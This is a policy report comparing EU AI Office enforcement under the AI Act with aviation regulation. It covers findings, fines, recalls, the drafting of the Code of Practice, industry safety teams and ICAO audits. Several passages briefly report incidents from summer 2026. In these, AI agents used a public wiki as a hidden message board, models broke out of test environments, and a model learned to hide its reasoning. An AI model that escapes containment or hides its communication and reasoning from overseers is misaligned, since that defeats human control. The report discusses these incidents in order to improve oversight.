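Companies could classify important changes as minor to avoid seeking approval. The AI Office could then miss an important change, as some FAA officials did with MCAS. It would therefore have to sample each company's log and test whether the changes were as minor as the company had decided. It should look beyond test scores, because a new training method can make a model's reasoning harder to follow without changing its abilities. A company that classified changes poorly would have to submit more of them for approval, just as an airline without full control over its changes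 cannot get a longer audit cycle.

The AI Office can't impose such a procedure under the present Code. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in the summer of 2027. Signatories could then accept the procedure or leave the Code, and the procedure would not bind Meta or any other provider that never signed. To make approval compulsory for every provider, the EU would have to amend the AI Act.

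## Findings, corrective action and penalties

An aviation inspector who finds a breach can give the airline up to three months to correct it, and the authority can ground the airline the same day if the danger is serious. The AI Office can question a developer, ask for changes and ultimately have the Commission impose a fine or demand a recall. For an ordinary lapse in safety work, however, it has no formal finding that carries a deadline and a known consequence for missing it.

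### Two levels of finding

The EU rule on breaches is ARO.GEN.350. In the version the UK's CAA applies, a level 2 finding is a breach that could lower safety or endanger a flight, such as gaps in the training records of a few cabin crew. A level 1 finding is a significant breach that does lower safety or seriously endangers flights. Fraud, persistent refusal of access and having no accountable manager are always level 1.

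After a level 1 finding, the authority must immediately prohibit or limit the activity concerned. Depending on the extent of the problem, it may also suspend, limit or revoke the certificate until the airline has corrected the problem. A limit can apply to only part of the airline's operation. For example, if only the turboprop pilots lack valid training, the authority can ground the turboprops without grounding the jets.

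After a level 2 finding, the authority gives the airline a period to correct the problem. Its length depends on the problem but is initially no more than three months. The period starts when the authority notifies the airline in writing, according to the CAA's *GM2 ARO.GEN.350(d) Findings and corrective actions*. The airline proposes a plan, and the authority decides whether it is good enough. If the airline can't produce an acceptable plan or doesn't carry it out in time, the authority must raise the finding to level 1.

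An observation ranks below both levels of finding. The EU's rules for aircraft maintenance organisations expressly allow inspectors to record one when, for example, a process is ineffective but breaks no rule. The CAA's text of ARO.GEN.350 covers only the two levels.

### One finding from discovery to closure

Suppose inspectors audit the regional-jet airline in Dublin in February 2027. Under the airline's manual, an investigator must assess every safety report within 14 days. The inspectors sample 40 reports and find that 11 went unassessed for more than two months, including one about a fast approach at the mountain airport. Nobody was hurt, but the airline could have missed a danger, so the inspectors raise a level 2 finding.

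The Irish Aviation Authority sends its letter on 1 March, so the airline has until 1 June at the latest. Under ORO.GEN.150, the matching rule for airlines, it must identify the root cause, draw up a plan and show the authority that the correction works.

The airline first offers to remind its staff of the 14-day limit. The authority rejects this because a reminder would not explain why the reports piled up. The airline looks again and finds that one of its two investigators left in November and that managers cancelled the monthly meeting where someone would have noticed the backlog. The authority accepts the airline's second plan, which is to clear the backlog by the end of March, hire another investigator and send the accountable manager a weekly count of overdue reports.

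By 1 June the airline has cleared the backlog, but the new investigator is still working out a notice period elsewhere. The authority may extend the deadline based on the agreed plan, and it extends it to 1 September. That month an inspector checks a new sample of 40 reports, sees that the airline assessed all of them on time, and closes the finding. The authority records the finding, the correction and the closing date.

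If the airline had hired nobody and let the backlog grow again, the authority would have had to treat the same problem as a level 1 finding. It might then have barred the airline from the mountain airport until someone was reading the reports.

### The FAA's preference for correction

The FAA adopted a similar approach to honest errors in 2015, under a policy it now calls its Compliance Program. If a breach comes from a flawed procedure, a misunderstanding or a lapse in skill, the inspector normally agrees on a correction with the airline or pilot and seeks no penalty. The agency keeps fines and suspensions mainly for people who break the rules deliberately or recklessly, and for companies that are unwilling or unable to comply.

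A mechanic might fit a part using an outdated page of the manual because the airline never distributed the new one. Fining the mechanic would discourage them from reporting future mistakes. Changing how the airline distributes updates would make the same mistake less likely across the workforce.

The weakness of the policy is that an inspector can accept a correction that does little to fix the problem. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had not evaluated whether the policy improved safety and had put no single office in charge of overseeing it. A year later the Transportation Department's Inspector General reviewed how inspectors handled maintenance breaches at American Airlines. In more than 90% of the sampled cases, inspectors had accepted an explanation that missed the root cause. They had also closed some cases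 before the airline finished its corrections.

These failures are a reason to check corrections more carefully, as the Irish inspector did with the second sample. They don't show that the FAA should have fined American for every breach, because fines don't identify root causes either.

### Fines in aviation

Since 2024, the basic maximum penalty for a large company under US aviation law has been $75,000 per violation, subject to adjustment for inflation. This is a small amount for an airline, but each flight can count as a separate violation. Southwest made 1,451 flights after it reported that it had missed fuselage checks. The maximum penalty for those flights would have been about $36 million at the limit of $25,000 per violation that applied then, and would be about $109 million at $75,000. The FAA proposed a penalty of less than a third of the $36 million for the whole case.

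Large manufacturers can easily absorb such fines. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations around the time of the door-plug accident, and for pressuring an employee to approve an aircraft that didn't meet the standards. The proposed fine was less than Boeing's average revenue for half an hour in 2024.

In the EU, each member state sets its own penalties for the airlines it supervises, so the maximum for the Dublin airline depends on Irish law. For companies that EASA certifies or that send it declarations, the Commission can impose fines of up to 4% of annual turnover at EASA's request. It can add daily payments of up to 2.5% of average daily turnover to make a company comply. It may impose fines or daily payments only where other measures, such as limiting a certificate, would be inadequate or disproportionate.

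### What the Commission can ask of a provider

The AI Office also prefers to begin with discussion. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice. In these, the Office assesses how a provider handles systemic risks and suggests improvements. The Commission expected to intensify the dialogues after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where they were not enough. PPC Land reported that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach".

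The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it must also take their commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine under Article 101. That would probably help a signatory that made an honest effort and fell short, but it should help much less if the company ignored its commitments.

When dialogue fails, the Commission can send an information request or evaluate the model. The next step is the European Commission's *Article 93*, which covers three kinds of measure:

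- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and authorised representatives
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level
- restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the four safety duties. Suppose the AI Office concludes that a company's risk assessment is careless. On a literal reading, it can't request a better one under the first item, and it would have to evaluate the model and establish a serious concern before requesting safeguards under the second. The third item requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, so the Commission has a clearer right to request a restriction of the model than to request a better risk assessment.

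The Commission could argue for a wider reading. According to a recital that Springlex (2024) reproduces, compliance with the obligations should be enforceable through requests for "appropriate measures", with no exception for Article 55. But a provider resisting such a request could rely on the wording of the article itself.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a company whose model is dangerously good at finding security holes might promise to sell that ability only to vetted customers. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

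A binding commitment is the closest thing in the rules for AI models to an agreed corrective plan. It depends on the company choosing to offer it, whereas an aviation authority can demand a plan.

### The September warning

On 11 September 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He mentioned a recall as a last resort.

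He was describing the Commission's powers and did not announce a recall. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises companies that build on a model to prepare for losing it. He notes that US restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June had shown how fast a model can become unavailable.

By 6 December the Commission had not opened proceedings against either company. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would be one way around the Act's exemption for research.

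### From suspicion to a fine

The European Commission can request measures under Article 93 of the AI Act before it opens a case. If it opens one, the procedural rules it must follow are in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which dates from July.

The Commission can also order interim measures before opening proceedings. Article 5 requires that the matter be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest protected by the Act, and that the provider appear at first sight to have broken the law. The Commission may then prevent a model from reaching the market. This power comes closest to an aviation authority's immediate response to a level 1 finding.

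The Commission's power to order interim measures may not be legally secure. The AI Act itself contains no interim measures for models, and it authorised the Commission only to write detailed arrangements and safeguards for its procedures. A provider could argue in court that blocking a product goes beyond procedure. The four grounds for a fine in Article 101 also do not expressly include disobeying an interim order, although the Commission could still fine the provider for the underlying breach.

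Once proceedings are open, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The company has at least 21 days to reply. The March 2026 draft set the minimum at 14 days, according to PPC Land (2026). The Commission can extend the deadline if the company asks before it passes and gives good reasons, and it may ignore late submissions.

The company's reply may not exceed 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, which leaves room for nearly 40,000 words. Annexes that only supply evidence don't count towards the limit. The company has to choose its arguments so that the AI Office's small staff aren't left searching thousands of pages for them.

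After the company receives the preliminary findings, it gets every document they mention, with business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts named by the company can normally see the unredacted file, but may not pass on what they read. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, both that person and the company under investigation must tell the Commission. The Commission does not disclose its internal documents or those of the scientific panel.

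If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it issues a decision closing the case. It can reopen the case if, for example, the company breaks a binding commitment, the decision was based on misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of a continuing breach. If a breach ends on 1 March 2027, the period runs until 1 March 2032. An information request on 1 March 2030 would restart the period, which would then run until 1 March 2035. The period ends after ten years no matter how many times it restarts, not counting time spent in the EU courts. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and this period can also restart.

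A case could take a large part of that time. The Commission opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. The model might no longer be on sale by the end of a case that long.

### How large the fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

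| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

For a large company, the maximum fine equals about eleven days of sales. A small developer could lose a much larger share of its income, and a laboratory with investors but no customers could face a fine of €15 million. However, the Commission must keep every fine proportionate.

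The same maximum fine applies to all four grounds: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access for an evaluation. Lawfare gave a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. A company therefore can't count on a lower fine for withholding evidence of a breach than for the breach itself.

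To fine a provider, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In setting the amount, it must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A company may decide to pay a single fine and carry on, so daily payments put more pressure on it to comply quickly. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payment" in its sentence on how to set the amount, but the sentence that grants the power to impose penalties covers only fines. The Commission would therefore have a weak legal basis for charging a provider by the day.

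### Stronger tools for chatbots than for models

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office a fuller set of steps for AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Under *Article 75c* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Office must tell the company in its preliminary findings what it thinks the company should do. If the Office confirms a breach, it adopts a formal decision of non-compliance and, where relevant, orders corrections within a reasonable period. The company must then describe what it has done. If it fails to comply, the Office can impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, this would be about €2.7 million a day.

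The company can also offer commitments. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires the AI Office to issue a reasoned decision rejecting any that would not ensure compliance. The Office may reclaim from the company the full cost of its work on cases of non-compliance.

The AI Office can order a company to correct a chatbot by a fixed date and charge the company for each day it is late, but the Office cannot issue such an order if the problem is how the company assesses the systemic risks of the underlying model.

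### What is missing between a letter and a fine

| Problem | Airline | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness that breaks no rule | Observation, where the rules provide for it | Comment in a compliance dialogue |
| An ordinary breach of a safety duty | Level 2 finding with a plan and a deadline | More dialogue, or proceedings for a fine |
| No correction by the deadline | The authority must raise the finding to level 1 | No automatic consequence |
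| Serious danger | Immediate limits, suspension or revocation | Requested measures, or interim measures in an emergency |

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but OpenAI appears to have reported one late. On 5 September 2026, the company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. According to press reports that Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the public confirmation.

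If the incident report was late, a fine of hundreds of millions of euros would be excessive for a first lapse, and a private reminder might change nothing. An aviation authority would raise a level 2 finding. It would ask who knew about the incident, why that person didn't report it, and what the company would change and by when. The authority would judge a second late report very differently, because it would have the first one on file with the company's promise to do better.

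Without such a record, a repeated lapse can look like a first one. The AI Office may keep careful notes of its dialogues, but the company doesn't know how seriously the Office took the problem or how long it will tolerate it.

### Could the AI Office create findings by guidance?

The AI Office could add most of the missing step without new legislation. The Commission could publish guidelines under which the Office grades the problems it finds, writes to the company and proposes a deadline. Three months would be too long for many AI problems, so the Office might allow two weeks for a plan and 30 days for the correction. The Office could request evidence under Article 91 to check the correction, and a misleading answer could lead to a fine.

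The Commission has done something similar in competition law, where it has published guidelines on how it calculates fines. EU courts expect it to follow such guidelines or give good reasons for departing from them. Providers would be more certain about what happens after each kind of lapse.

Guidelines can't create new duties, so a provider could refuse to submit a corrective plan without breaking the law. Refusing would be risky, however, because after a written warning the provider could hardly deny that it had at least been negligent. The underlying breach would also last longer, and its duration is a factor in setting the fine.

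The grade for serious findings would remain the weak point. Aviation rules require an authority to limit or stop the dangerous activity after a level 1 finding. The AI Office could promise in its guidelines to seek a restriction whenever it found an equally serious breach, but it would still have to meet the conditions in Article 93 or in the rules on interim measures. Only legislators could give it a firm power to order corrections under Article 55 or impose daily payments on model providers.

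The guidelines could also cover honest mistakes. Negligence is enough for a fine under Article 101, so a company that reports its own mistake may be giving the Commission evidence for a fine. The Commission could say in advance that it will normally not seek a fine if a company reports a lapse promptly, has already stopped it and corrects the cause. The FAA also requires the company to have stopped the violation, a condition its inspector ignored at Southwest. Providers will watch how the Commission treats OpenAI and Anthropic, because both disclosed their summer incidents.

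Grading findings would lead some engineers who now speak freely to the AI Office to bring lawyers, for fear that any weakness could end up in a formal letter. But airlines still talk to their inspectors between findings, and an inspector can raise a weakness as an observation without alleging a breach. The extra work is a more serious concern for a unit of 38 people. A finding that nobody follows up would do more harm than an informal comment, because the company would learn that deadlines are not enforced.

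### Recalling a model and grounding an airline

Regulators have grounded even important aircraft models. In March 2019 authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, and in the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months. Regulators have been slower to ground whole airlines. In February 1996 an FAA office suggested that the agency consider recertifying ValuJet, an American low-cost airline with a poor safety record. The airline kept flying until June, a month after one of its aircraft crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board.

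Grounding an airline is easier than banning a leading AI model. An airline can't fly commercially without a certificate, so the authority can ground it by suspending that certificate, and passengers can usually book with a competitor. A model needs no certificate, and the Commission would have to justify taking it away from the hospitals, software companies and public offices that depend on it. Some could switch to another model within days, but others would have to retest their products.

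Europe has a precedent from the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The order worked quickly, but ChatGPT was four months old and few Italian businesses depended on it.

A ban now would also have worse political consequences. After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. The US could respond more harshly if the EU banned a leading American company's best model.

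Even a successful ban might not remove the danger. Grounding an aircraft keeps it from crashing, but a model withdrawn from the EU market can keep running in California and reach European computers over the internet. The models that broke out during tests in the summer did so without any European customer using them. A recall would also not affect weights that a company has already published.

The Commission would be more credible if it threatened narrower restrictions. It could ask a provider to switch off a model's ability to operate computers, limit its cybersecurity functions to vetted customers or delay one new version, while most people kept using the rest. Aviation authorities do the same when they bar an airline from a difficult airport but let it fly elsewhere. To choose such a restriction, the AI Office would have to know which ability is dangerous and test whether users can bypass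 the restriction.

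## Rules and safety work shared between industry and regulator

US airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA choose safety measures together, and each company then decides whether to adopt them. In the EU, AI companies helped shape the Code of Practice, which is their main way to show that they comply with the law.

### How the Commercial Aviation Safety Team works

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission responded by setting a goal to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years, and in 1997 industry and government founded the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue it. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described its method in AeroSafety World (2007).

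The team has one chair from industry and one from government. Its members include Boeing, Airbus, airline associations, the FAA, NASA, and pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions. They send senior people who can commit their organisations to act. Nobody has to join, discussions are confidential, and no one may pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent.

CAST first studied crashes in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Analysts set out the sequence of events in ten well-documented accidents and noted what people had done wrong or failed to do. They found 106 possible remedies and scored each for its likely effect.

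A second group assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, practical in daily operations and acceptable to the public. It also considered how long the remedy would take and whether it needed a lengthy rule change. This work produced eight safety projects, with plans that specified who would do what, by when and at what cost.

To track results, a permanent group of analysts weights past accidents by severity, estimates how much of the risk each project could remove, and checks how much of the project companies have carried out. By October 2007, CAST had developed 65 projects and completed 40. It put the total cost at $540 million over 13 years and expected the projects to save more than $670 million a year in accident costs.

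Adoption is voluntary, but according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), inspectors check whether each airline has used its SMS to consider the risks that CAST identified. If it hasn't, the inspector may schedule extra surveillance.

### The 83% fall in fatality risk

The FAA says that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. It doesn't show the calculation, but ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview* explains the measure that CAST uses. Analysts add up the share of people on board who died in each accident, then divide the total by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one, as do two crashes that each kill half.

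From 1987 to 2000, US airlines had 77 accidents that killed someone on board or destroyed the aircraft. Together, these accidents killed the equivalent of 43.9 full planeloads of people over about 118 million flights, or one planeload per 2.7 million flights. The measure excludes security events such as the hijackings of September 2001.

Later figures show a fall of similar size. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents, equal to 13.9 planeloads. That is about 0.6 planeloads a year, down 81% from 3.1 in the earlier period, before any adjustment for the number of flights. With so few deaths, the result for a short period depends heavily on luck, because one crash without survivors would exceed the average loss for a whole year.

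Matthews gave a lower figure, 73% by 2007, but it was calculated differently. CAST's analysts estimated how much of the risk in past accidents CAST's projects would have removed. Matthews presented this estimate as an actual decline in risk, although it depends on the analysts' own judgement of how well the projects work.

CAST deserves only part of the credit for the 83%, since the FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Equipment that warns pilots of approaching terrain did much to end crashes into the ground. The FAA made it compulsory in 2000 for turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats, so that part of the improvement came at least partly from a binding rule.

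MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports that Arnold Barnett and his colleagues found the worldwide risk of dying on a flight halves about every decade. If the United States had followed that trend, its risk would have fallen by about 50% in ten years. The comparison is imperfect because other countries copied CAST. China, for example, committed to 27 of its measures.

CAST also began after an unusually bad run of accidents, so some improvement was likely anyway. The joint work probably made flying safer, but the 83% figure doesn't show by how much.

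### Pooling flight data

As accidents became rare, the few that remained had no common causes, so CAST turned to voluntary reports and data from ordinary flights, according to a presentation published by NHTSA (2016), the US road-safety agency. Much of this information now comes through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the nonprofit organisation MITRE runs for the FAA and industry. By 2018, 46 scheduled airlines were taking part, and operators responsible for 99% of US commercial airline operations were supplying data.

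Pooled data can reveal a problem that looks minor at any one airline. Pilots at several airlines reported that their terrain-warning equipment sometimes sounded an alarm when they were in no danger, and some had begun to take the alarms less seriously. ASIAS analysts worked out what set off the false alarms, and CAST agreed on two measures to reduce them. Pilots then reported fewer false alarms.

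Since then, the FAA and industry have placed CAST and similar groups for helicopters, private flying and drones under a new body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team. Companies can enter hazards in a shared registry. If the team confirms that a hazard affects more than one company or part of the industry, it assigns the problem to one of the groups. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) stresses that no regulation requires anyone to participate or adopt the resulting measures.

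Companies worry that journalists or lawyers could obtain what they share. In October 2026 the FAA therefore exempted most of this information from freedom-of-information requests (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The protection can last indefinitely, but it doesn't cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse. The FAA may still publish findings with the names removed.

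Having the data doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found records of 85 dangerously close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in roughly the previous three years. The FAA's *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout* describes a later meeting with airlines, where the agency discussed its analysis of other airports with helicopter routes and its plans to use AI to search ASIAS data.

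Europe has a similar programme, Data4Safety, which EASA first tested with a small group of airlines, manufacturers and national authorities. Members voluntarily combine flight data and safety reports with information on weather and air traffic. The programme adds to compulsory reporting under EU law, which requires airlines to report certain dangerous events to their authority within 72 hours.

### Who writes aviation's binding rules

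Industry helps choose CAST's voluntary measures, but it only advises on binding rules. In the United States, the FAA publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone, and issues the final rule. In the EU, EASA drafts and consults on the detailed rules, and the Commission adopts them after a vote by member states.

Companies have many chances to influence the result of this shared work. For example, the FAA set up a committee on pilots' mental health made up of trade associations, pilots' and controllers' organisations, academics and medical professionals. The FAA received the committee's recommendations in April 2024 and began to act on them in May.

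An airline must obey a rule even if it argued against it. AI providers must also comply with Article 55, but they can refuse to sign the Code, which gave them bargaining power that airlines lack.

### How the experts drafted the Code

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, which started work in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. One group handled transparency and copyright, while the other three handled the safety rules on risk identification, technical safeguards and companies' internal governance. According to PPC Land, the chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

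The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected comments after each. They missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 and delivered the final text on 10 July.

Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, found that 15 US companies were on the reported invitation list, nearly half the total. Some 350 other organisations were limited to the working groups and plenary meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not comment or unmute themselves during meetings.

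According to the investigation's sources, the other participants were promised the minutes of the provider workshops but never received them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

The chairs had good reason to meet the providers separately, since only those companies knew in detail how they tested their models. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. But the chairs could have circulated the minutes of those meetings with trade secrets removed.

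### What changed in the safety chapter

The clearest link between a company's request and a change in the text concerns discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. In lobbying papers that the investigators obtained, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that assessing it become optional. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration".

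The drafters' own reason, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, was that the companies building products on a model should deal with such risks, because the model's developer can't foresee every use. A bank that uses a chatbot to screen loan applicants, for example, knows more than the developer about who is being refused. The third draft also cited existing laws on data protection and online platforms.

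Civil society groups rejected this reasoning. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) argued that the Act requires providers to address all systemic risks, whatever duties other companies have. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) added that the other laws don't cover the risks these models pose to fundamental rights. Current and former members of the European Parliament complained that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law they had passed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

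Both sides could find support in the Act. It defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas much older and weaker software can also discriminate. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights. The final Code doesn't restore discrimination to the compulsory list, though signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks.

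The lobbying papers show that the drafters made the change Google and Microsoft wanted, but not that the lobbying was the reason.

Companies didn't get everything they asked for. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to compulsory risk assessments by outsiders, arguing they could expose trade secrets and cause delays. It also complained that reports every six months would keep essential staff from their work. The final Code kept both requirements, with exemptions.

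### Did companies have too much influence?

In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of letting a few US companies see the latest text and discuss it in private meetings shortly before drafting ended. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works at The Future Society. They argued that the Commission had come to measure success by whether big companies signed, so the companies could threaten not to sign unless the drafters weakened the Code.

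Nemitz and Oueslati date Meta's announcement of its refusal to February 2025, five months before the final text, but Corporate Europe Observatory describes Meta's position at that stage as a demand for significant changes. Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Google complained to the Commission that other participants in the process heavily outnumbered model developers.

In April 2025 the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that European industry broadly agreed that the Act and the Code went too far.

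Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office organise the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and its two partner organisations also had links to large technology companies. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments that fed into the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and another group planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

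The chairs of the safety chapter said it was shaped by feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, they acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but they didn't say which requests they had accepted or why. They still considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

The drafters could have answered many of the accusations by publishing a table of the main requests, who made them and how the drafters responded. The next drafters could publish one without revealing any trade secrets.

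### The Signatory Taskforce

On 2 February 2026 the AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026). Companies that had signed the Code set up the taskforce to help signatories apply it consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. The European Commission's Vademecum sets out the taskforce's rules of procedure and lists its members. The Commission's page on the Code has no minutes, incident studies or recommended safety measures from the taskforce.

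A forum for interpreting the Code is useful. Signatories need to know, for example, when a change to a model is "material" enough to require a new risk assessment. If the AI Office answered each company separately, two companies could follow different rules without knowing it.

Members of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) start with a hazard, look for its cause, agree on a remedy and check whether it worked. They include pilots and air traffic controllers, who often see hazards first. The signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, by contrast, are companies, and Meta has not signed.

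The taskforce could take on similar work without a new law. In the Code's recitals, signatories already recognise the value of sharing model evaluation methods and working with researchers and regulators. In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, through which member companies share information about threats and weaknesses, but no regulator chairs it.

### What a joint safety team for AI could do

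The incidents of summer 2026 would be a good first subject. Engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic could set out, step by step, how their models got out of the test environments, then look for remedies that would have worked in more than one case. One candidate is to check automatically before every test that the model can't reach the internet. Each company would report whether it had adopted the check and how often the check found an open connection. The results would reveal little about how anyone builds a model.

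Other hazards would be harder to discuss. A company that explains how its model learned to hide its reasoning might also reveal a valuable training method. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, so the team would need clear rules on what to leave out. The team would also struggle to measure success as CAST does, because there is no agreed AI equivalent of the number of flights.

Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI than in aviation. An airline's data are hard to recognise among those of 45 others, but with four or five leading AI developers, readers could often guess whose model was involved. The AI Office also investigates these companies. The Code's recitals state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but they don't stop the Commission from using the report as evidence.

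The AI Office could ask an independent organisation to hold the raw data, as MITRE does for US airlines, and itself receive only the hazards and remedies. The Office would also have to promise not to seek fines based on information shared in the team, with exceptions for deliberate or reckless conduct like those in the FAA's October order. Companies would still have a separate duty to report serious incidents, so they couldn't use the team to hide an incident from the regulator.

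## The AI Office measured against ICAO's eight critical elements

ICAO audits the states that supervise airlines, checking each state against eight "critical elements" of a working oversight system. No outside body does the same for the AI Office. Based on the public record up to early December 2026, the Office partly meets five of the elements and fails two, and it is too early to judge the eighth.

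### Why aviation audits its regulators

When an Irish airline flies to Toronto, Canadian officials rely largely on the Irish Aviation Authority's inspection rather than first inspecting the airline's whole organisation themselves. Under the Chicago Convention, states also recognise each other's airworthiness certificates, as long as the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. This arrangement fails if an authority issues certificates without proper checks, which passengers have no way of noticing.

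ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2017) describes weak oversight as a common problem and one reason states could not fully comply with international safety rules. In 1992 ICAO's member states reaffirmed their duty to supervise, and in 1996 ICAO began voluntary assessments. ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011) explains that only the assessed state received the full report. The assessments found numerous deficiencies in their first two years, and in 1998 the member states agreed to compulsory audits of every state. The audits began in 1999, and by 2025 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members.

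### How ICAO scores a state

ICAO's auditors examine the government's oversight, not the airlines. They work through a list of "protocol questions", which numbered 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one critical element and one subject area, such as aircraft operations or accident investigation. For example, auditors might check whether the authority has a method for calculating how many inspectors it needs.

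The auditors mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory. If the state can't produce enough evidence, the answer is not satisfactory. ICAO leaves out questions that don't apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country that designs no aircraft. It then calculates the state's "effective implementation":

Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

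Suppose 90 of the 790 questions don't apply to a country, which leaves 700. The auditors find 490 answers satisfactory, so the country scores 70%. Over the next two years it hires inspectors and starts audits it had neglected. ICAO verifies the evidence and changes 35 more answers to satisfactory, which raises the score to 525 out of 700, or 75%.

ICAO also scores each element separately, because a country can do reasonably well overall and still have a serious weakness in one element. If 60 of the 700 questions concern resolving safety issues and the country satisfies only 24 of them, it scores 40% on that element.

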